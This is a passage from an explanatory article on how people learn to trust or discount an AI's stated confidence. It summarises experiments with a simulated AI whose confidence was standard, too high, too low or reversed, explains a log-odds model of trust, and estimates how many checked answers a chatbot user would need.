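Informative expressions of doubt seem to be better at preventing a loss of trust than at repairing one. In the betting game, people tolerated many errors that came with low scores. But after five confident errors, 45 questions with informative scores did not bring their bets back up. The scores did help them judge answers well again, which arguably matters more than whether they felt confident. The whole game took only about seven minutes, so bets might also recover in a longer study.

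Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, examined how people learn to use an AI's stated confidence to judge whether it is right. They showed 200 people a simulated AI's verdicts on which colour of dot was more common in an animation. The colours were equally common, so people could judge the AI only by its stated confidence. The AI was right half the time, and after each of 50 verdicts people found out whether they had judged it correctly.

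| The AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 verdicts | People's accuracy, last 10 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was always too confident or too cautious. They found it much harder to correct for an AI with reversed confidence, which was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right, and 44% of the people who faced this never learned to use the AI's confidence well.

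Li and Steyvers explain the learning with two quantities, baseline trust (*b*) and sensitivity to the AI's confidence (*w*):

log-odds of the AI being right, as the person sees it = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the stated confidence

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0 at 50%. At the start, *b* averaged 0.60 and *w* 0.69, so people treated "90%" as about an 89% chance of being right and "30%" as about 50%. After each verdict, both quantities change in proportion to the person's surprise. The surprise is 0.89 for an error at "90%" and 0.50 for an error at "30%", so at the same learning rate the confident error lowers baseline trust almost twice as much. An error at "30%" also raises *w*, because the low confidence was warranted, so a person can end up trusting the AI's answers slightly less but its stated confidence slightly more.

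Trust may not always fall faster than it rises. In the model, baseline trust changed more readily after errors when the AI was overconfident, but more readily after right answers when it was underconfident.

### How long it takes to learn what a hedge is worth

People in these experiments needed a few dozen answers to learn, or about 20 in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game. But the experiments made this unusually easy. Participants got immediate feedback, and the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, which real models' confidence does not do.

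Suppose a chatbot's confident answers are right 90% of the time and its hedged ones 60%. A user would need to know whether about 15 answers of each kind were right for the difference to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If the rates were 85% and 75%, she would need about 126 of each.

The man with the headache rarely finds out whether an answer was right. If he found out for one answer in ten, he would need to ask about 300 questions even in the easier case. By then the company might have replaced the model. What he learned also might not apply to drugs, since Liu and Cohan found that the same hedge can express different levels of confidence depending on the kind of question. The company could save him much of this work by testing the chatbot on questions about medicines and publishing how often its "probably" answers are right.
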